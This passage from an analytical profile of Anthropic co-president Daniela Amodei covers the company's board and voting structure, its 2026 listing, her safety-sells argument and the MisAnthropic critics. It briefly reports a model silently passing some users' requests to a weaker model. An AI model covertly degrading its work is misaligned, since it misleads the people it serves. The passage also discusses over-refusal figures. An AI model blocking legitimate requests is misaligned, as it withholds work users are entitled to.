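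The date she became chair is uncertain. Anthropic described her only as co-founder and president when it announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board, which he did by May 2026. It used the same description in June, when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee. The Information's list of directors from May does not identify her as chair either. Press releases often mention only a person's main job, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests she became chair between June and October, when the company was preparing to go public.

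A chair normally runs the board's meetings, shapes the agenda and has one vote, like any other director. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

Anthropic splits votes among several classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) describes this structure in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

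| Who holds the votes | What they decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC, with one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose | Most of the founders must agree; the share lapses once fewer than three have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
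| Holders of Class A shares, including the public | The other 49.9% | Cannot outvote a united LLC |
| Employees other than the founders, with Class E shares | A few limited matters | No general vote |

Partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold a further class that has no vote unless the law requires one.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative chaired it, and the other trustees were Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put more pressure on this unusual structure.

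Amodei's power under these rules depends on the other founders. If a larger company offered to buy Anthropic, she and any three other founders could block the sale through the LLC, even if every other shareholder wanted it. If only Dario sided with her, the other five would outvote them and the LLC would vote yes. If the founders split three against three and the seventh abstained, the Class F share would follow the way the Class A votes divided, so the Class A shareholders would decide. The directors chosen by the Trust could also stop the sale before any shareholder vote, because it would normally need the board's approval first.

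Without the LLC she would have little say as a shareholder. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Her stake is therefore about 1.4 per cent, and the seven founders together own about a tenth. The LLC gives the founders control, which they keep even after giving away the 80 per cent of their shares that each has pledged.

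A board normally appoints and dismisses a company's officers, so directors chosen by the Trust could also, if they acted together, remove her as president or Dario as chief executive. They would find it harder to remove her from the board, because the founders' vote controls the seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

In practice the Trust has been weaker than its formal majority suggests. According to loops, the board had seven seats in early October 2026: two for the siblings, one for Yasmin Razavi, representing the investors, and four for the Trust, one of them vacant. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and Dario would have broken a tie. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Amodei cannot do this alone, but she is well placed to help organise it because she manages most of the employees and shares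 a vote with the other founders.

### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. It sold shares at $83 each (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*) and raised more than $81 billion from the public, according to Cox. This was the largest share offering on record. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, compared with $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day.

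Suppliers including Google (about $10 billion) and Broadcom (about $1 billion) also bought shares privately at about the same time. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs.

The public offering covered only about 6 per cent of the company, so it barely reduced the founders' control, but it made the public benefit duty easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private company must together hold 2 per cent of its shares to sue the directors over how they balance profit and public purpose. At the May valuation, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

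## Her public statements on safety, her recognition and her company's critics

Amodei's main public argument is that customers want AI they can rely on, so safety work also helps Anthropic sell. Similar work at Stripe had mostly prevented losses. She was already making this argument when Anthropic had barely begun to sell anything. Business Insider profiled her in April 2023 under a headline about turning trust and safety into "a feature, not a bug", and Fast Company published a piece in September on how she was keeping AI from "spinning out of control".

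In 2023, a couple of weeks before Anthropic closed a $450 million funding round, Amodei told an interviewer that the company might be wrong for investors who cared only about returns. Her warning suggests that she did not expect safety always to be profitable.

By late 2025 she could cite Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune cover story, reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25 per cent. OpenAI disputed the numbers.

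In February 2026 she appeared on ABC News to discuss Anthropic's first Super Bowl advertisement and what AI means for children. In the Stanford interview, she said Anthropic had kept advertising out of Claude partly because people tell an AI system more personal things than they post on social media. The siblings' interview for Bloomberg's programme The Circuit, *Inside Anthropic: the $965 Billion AI Titan* (2026), included a related argument that a company whose income conflicts with its values ends up betraying them or becoming irrelevant. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people on their screens, while businesses pay for useful work. This argument is stronger than the one about customers because it doesn't require anyone to care about safety when they choose a model.

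Her fullest statement on safety is in the interview McDowell published in June 2026. She said that businesses are averse to risk and that none of them wants Claude to make more things up. Until recently, she had thought safety and business were "100% in alignment", but she said that now "the tension is about time", because models improve faster than Anthropic can work out their risks. She gave the delayed release of the Mythos models as an example, and said she found it uncomfortable to tell customers they had to wait.

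### Which harms customers pay to avoid

Customers mostly notice the harms that fall on them. If Claude invents a figure in a bank's report or reveals a company's secret, the customer has to deal with the result and will pay for a model that does this less often. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure.

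But Kahn attributed Claude's success mainly to its better performance, especially in coding. The design software company Figma chose Claude for one product because its code was "consistently impressive", and kept using OpenAI and Google models for others. A cautious company probably shortlists Claude for its safety, then makes its final choice on performance and price.

Some of what Anthropic sells as safety is also reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, summed up what customers want as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Fraudsters want that too, so a more reliable model is more dangerous when they use it, unless the company also finds and blocks people who misuse it.

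Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, to try to write malware and to steal Mexican government data, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The victims had no part in choosing Claude. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its products can already do. Anthropic does have a team that investigates suspicious users, and Kahn reports that it caught Chinese hackers attacking infrastructure networks in Vietnam and North Koreans using Claude to get IT jobs under false pretences. Customer demand probably doesn't explain this work, since few buyers would ever know if Anthropic stopped.

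Amodei's favourite comparison, with social media, has the same problem. At Stanford, and earlier at a Bloomberg summit that Quartz covered, she said AI companies should learn from that industry, whose founders chased growth without thinking through what could go wrong. But advertisers kept paying these companies long after the harm to teenagers was common knowledge, so her example supports relying on conscience or regulation more than trusting customers.

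Some safeguards annoy paying customers. In June 2026, AI researchers discovered that Fable 5, then a new Anthropic model, silently passed their requests to a weaker model if they seemed to be using it to build their own AI. After complaints, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, Fortune reported. The company deserves some credit for keeping it, because dropping it would have pleased customers more.

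The September 2026 changes are harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's newest models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning customers that its new model's safeguards might block legitimate work.

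Suppose a filter blocks 100 of every 10,000 biology questions, and two of those blocked come from someone dangerous. Cutting blocks by 85 per cent leaves 15. If Anthropic has built a better filter, both dangerous questions are still among the 15 and everyone benefits. If it has only made the old filter less strict, one or both may get through. Honest customers will be equally pleased either way, so only tests for dangerous uses, not sales, can show which has happened.

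Cyberattacks are a mixed case, because the customers are also possible victims. *Inside Anthropic* includes the claim that some of the first companies to try Mythos called it a "super weapon" and asked Anthropic not to release it. Amodei described customers who believed in cyber defence but still really wanted access, and each company would presumably prefer that the others wait.

Her brother Dario has been blunter about the commercial downside of safety work. Fortune reported that in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. The siblings don't necessarily disagree, since safety work can help sales when it protects customers but often costs money when it protects other people.

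In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in Time, Dario Amodei argued that his company could start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions to compete. But rivals have a commercial reason to copy only the precautions that win customers. The others would have to spread through embarrassment, regulation or the good intentions of the people in charge.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. They write that Anthropic warns this could escape human control "yet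 races to build it first".

The signatories are an unusual mixture. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This range suggests that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories could not agree on what the company should do instead. A few also have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

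The first of three charges in CAIS's announcement is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic's founders could answer that somebody will build it anyway, so a careful company should be at the front. That answer is much more convincing from a company that would stop if it could not make its models safe.

This makes the second charge the most serious. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which tests and safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It used to include commitments to pause that applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did, but the company dropped these in February 2026. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. Cox reports that in September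 Dario published an essay calling for a global slowdown. That would do more good than a lone pause, but Anthropic cannot bring it about by itself.

The episode is also a fair test of Amodei's argument about customers. If buyers and investors valued the promise to pause, abandoning it should have hurt Anthropic, but the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Buyers and investors evidently didn't value the promise highly, although better products could have hidden a small loss of trust.

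The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The company's record is mixed. It gave feedback on a contested California safety bill in 2024, and later endorsed a California law that makes AI companies disclose how they try to prevent catastrophes. The White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite, saying it exaggerated the dangers to get rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors. The statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" is vague enough to cover both complaints.

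One signatory, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more careful argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than others, but he was sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to end the conditions that make it seem necessary. Dario's essay is some evidence of such an effort, but Soares argues that the company's leaders do far less than their stated beliefs require.

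### The company's reply and the Nasdaq speech

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei appears to have answered the statement directly. The closest response is the company's September reply to Jacob Coxon, who had accused it of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had weakened seven months earlier.

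The claim about safeguards has some support. Fortune noted in its 2025 profile of Amodei that independent testers generally found Claude harder to trick into breaking its rules than competing models. But this only compares Anthropic with other AI companies, and the coalition objects that the whole race is reckless, so even the best safeguards in the industry might not be good enough.

Amodei spoke at Nasdaq on 19 November, the day after the statement appeared. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman* that her brother Dario talked about curing disease, economic growth and existential risk. She told stories about customers, including a school principal in Brazil and a Massachusetts company, founded in 1852, that makes police badges. She said a large part of the reason for going public was to have more people invested in building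 AI well.

She then told anyone watching who was uneasy about AI that the technology needed them, "not your trust, not your use, but your voice". This was a gracious thing to say on a day of celebration, and a change from her usual argument, which is aimed at customers. It's less clear how uneasy people would be heard. People who buy shares get a vote, but the founders can outvote them. She probably had politics in mind. At Stanford she had said that AI and jobs would become a political issue that a technology company could not handle alone, and that she hoped companies and regulators would write sensible rules together.

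### Rankings

Time put Amodei and Dario on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2023, in a joint entry as the heads of Anthropic. Fortune has ranked her individually on its Most Powerful Women list, which she entered at No. 94 in 2024. She appeared again in 2025 and reached No. 22 in 2026.

Her rank changed much more than her job did. In its 2024 profile of her, Fortune gave Anthropic's reported valuation as more than $18 billion and called her one of the few female leaders in generative AI. A year later it gave $61.5 billion and credited her with leading the teams that make the models safe and trustworthy. By May 2026 the company was worth more than 50 times the 2024 figure. Lists of powerful people mostly measure the size of the organisation a person helps to run and how well editors know their name. They are poor evidence of how well she manages Anthropic, and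 even weaker evidence of whether its models are safe.

Fortune also put the siblings on its cover in December 2025. *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei* (Hinchliffe, 2025) highlighted her remark that she had probably been the leader most "skeptical and scared" of how fast the company was growing. She added that she kept being surprised that it didn't fall apart.

### Her wealth and the pledge

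Amodei's fortune is nearly all Anthropic stock. She owns about 241 million shares, worth $20.0 billion at the offer price of $83. Estimates published in the days around the listing ranged from $19.8 billion to $24 billion. The lowest is consistent with a count of about 239 million shares at the same price. Most of the remaining spread comes from the share price, which moved a great deal in two days.

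| Moment in 2026 | Price per share | Value of 241 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| October filing, at the last private price | about $59 | $14.1 billion |
| Offer price, 19 November | $83 | $20.0 billion |
| First-day peak, company worth $2 trillion | about $111 | $26.7 billion |
| End of first day, company worth $1.75 trillion | about $97 | $23.3 billion |
| Close on 20 November | $88.91 | $21.4 billion |

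(The two first-day prices are estimates. They assume that $83 a share valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion.)

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) used the first of these prices, and CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* used the second. Cox's "more than $23 billion" matches the share price at the end of the first day. Hinchliffe's $24 billion implies either a share price of almost $100 or other assets besides the shares. None of this is cash, and Amodei could not sell a stake of that size quickly without pushing the price down.

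Under the founders' 80 per cent pledge, Amodei would give away about 193 million shares, worth $16 billion at the offer price, and keep about $4 billion. The seven founders' pledges together came to nearly $80 billion even at the October price. But Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Nobody can force the founders to honour it, so the test will be how much Amodei has actually given in ten years or so.

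### Effective altruism

Effective altruists commonly advise giving away most of a fortune, but Amodei reportedly avoids the label. Commentators still raise it, largely because of her husband, Holden Karnofsky. He co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's best-known organisations, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He later ran Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

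Another reason is that Anthropic's first investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Karnofsky's old foundation, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his fraud conviction. Critics on the right have used these ties to portray Anthropic as the business arm of a campaign to frighten people about AI. Critics closer to the MisAnthropic coalition worry that people who are sure they are working for the greater good excuse themselves too much.

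Nobody can establish what Amodei believes from her marriage or an investor's opinions. But these connections do create ordinary conflicts of interest, however she describes herself. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of AI safety research, including work by people who assess and criticise companies like hers. In early 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife is president and his brother-in-law is chief executive.
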